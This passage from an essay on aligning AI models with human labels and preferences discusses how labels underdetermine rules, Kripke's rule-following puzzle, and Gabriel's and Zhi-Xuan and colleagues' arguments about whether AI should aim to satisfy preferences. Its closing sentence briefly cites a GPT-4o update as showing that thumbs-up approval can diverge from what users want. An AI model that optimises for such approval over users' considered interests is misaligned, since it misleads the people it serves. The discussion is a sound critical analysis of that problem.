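Even perfect labels would not determine which standard the labellers were applying. Suppose they chose the more accurate answer in every comparison about health. If every question in the dataset was under 500 words, the labels fit both "prefer the accurate answer" and "prefer the accurate answer to questions under 500 words, and the longer answer otherwise". Ten unlabelled comparisons could be labelled in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and the existing labels are logically consistent with all of them. Which of these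 a reward model produces depends partly on its architecture and earlier training.

Gabriel describes a related problem in inferring people's goals from their behaviour. For any behaviour we observe, many reward functions would make it the best thing to do. The same problem arises in the wasps' nest example, where the noisy labeller's chance of choosing an answer was σ(k × the difference in value). If we reverse the sign of k and of every value, the two changes cancel and the predicted probabilities stay the same. The labels therefore fit two people equally well, one who usually picks the answer she values more, and one with the opposite values who usually picks the answer she values less. We reject the second possibility because of what we already believe about people, not because of anything in the labels. According to work by Armstrong and Mindermann that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, a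 preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

More data can rule out many odd rules. For example, labels on long questions would test the 500-word rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a harder problem in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which Saul Kripke sharpened in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In Kripke's example, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. We assume she meant addition by "plus", but her past answers also fit "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 plus 57, she should answer 125 if she meant addition and 5 if she meant quus. She can say she meant addition, but Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her made that true. He argues that neither her past answers nor anything in her mind would settle it, because any instructions she gave herself would also need interpreting.

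The same doubt applies to "helpful". A longer rubric adds more words for labellers to interpret and more examples they could extend in different ways. If Kripke's sceptic is right, there may be no fact about which complete rule a labeller was following. Many philosophers reject this scepticism because they think a person's dispositions or intentions fix what she means. The puzzle also affects arithmetic as much as ethics, so it gives no special reason to doubt moral labels.

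On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein's solution is that we treat someone as following a rule when her answers agree with ours often enough. Training and shared discussion would then reduce errors and also help make "applying the rubric correctly" meaningful. Kripke warns that this doesn't mean the correct sum is, by definition, whatever most people say it is. Labellers could likewise share an understanding of "helpful" and still all be wrong about a particular answer.

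### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences?

A developer who treats labels as evidence has to decide what they should be evidence of. Many researchers would say people's preferences, but Gabriel rejects this answer, as do Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for partly different reasons.

Gabriel compares several possible targets, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. Instructions can be taken too literally, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Intentions can be harmful or ill-informed. He sees three problems with the preferences people reveal through their choices. People sometimes want things that harm them, for instance because of addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve.

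Better information would correct some preferences, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests are a safer guide than preferences, but people aren't entitled to steal just because it is in their interest. Gabriel therefore wants AI to follow moral principles that can combine a user's wishes with limits on what the system may do.

He wants developers to choose principles that people could accept for their own different reasons, rather than try to work out the true moral theory. People hold different reasonable views, and even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. He considers human rights, the veil of ignorance and democratic methods as ways to find such principles, and sees weaknesses in each. For example, people who seem to agree on "fairness" may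 disagree about whether it applies only to procedures or also to who benefits.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when someone labels which of two answers is more truthful, she is judging how good the answer is as an answer from an assistant, not reporting what she wants for herself. A driving examiner similarly judges how well a candidate drives. A machine can learn a standard from such labels. On this view, Ouyang and colleagues misdescribed their own project when they said that it aligned a model to the preferences of a group of people.

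The correction is persuasive for most of the InstructGPT criteria, though not for the closing question about which answer labellers would rather receive themselves.

They propose that each AI system should meet standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A tutor and a search engine could have different standards. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good human assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what the other person wants, leaves hard personal choices to that person and refuses to harm others. In the antibiotics case, such an assistant would give the accurate answer and could do so kindly.

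They also distinguish a standard from the method a developer uses to meet it. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Counting votes measures how much they'd enjoy it, but if the aim is to decide what the chatbot should do, it might be better to give copyright holders a veto. A developer can therefore use preference labels as a practical tool without accepting that the majority's preference makes an answer right.

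The case for using preferences is still strong, partly because it respects people's own judgement. Adults generally know more about their own lives than a developer does, and overruling them for their own good is a serious step. A role-based standard could become a way of making the developer's opinion of what users ought to want look respectable. There is also no agreed replacement for preferences. The negotiations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for have mostly not taken place, and if they did, the negotiators would presumably express preferences between standards. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also favours principles from a fair public process, but recognises that developers' early design choices and intentions matter a great deal in the meantime. Preference labels at least give people outside the company some influence, and developers already know how to collect them.

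Critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept part of this argument. They think learning from preferences is reasonable for systems with narrow uses, such as planning a trip, and their ideal assistant still has to learn what each user wants. They object to making those wants the final standard for a system that advises people across their whole lives. The lack of an agreed alternative is a good reason to keep using preferences for now, but it doesn't show that satisfying them is the right aim.

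The appeal to respect also supports following users' preferences much better than it supports following labellers'. A woman who wants blunt answers about her own illness has a claim to get them, because it is her illness. A contractor who chose the gentler answer for her, under a rubric she has never seen, wasn't exercising her judgement. Respecting her judgement would mean asking her what she wants, in a way that captures more than her first reaction. The GPT-4o update showed that a thumbs-up may have little to do with what people want from an assistant once they've thought about it.
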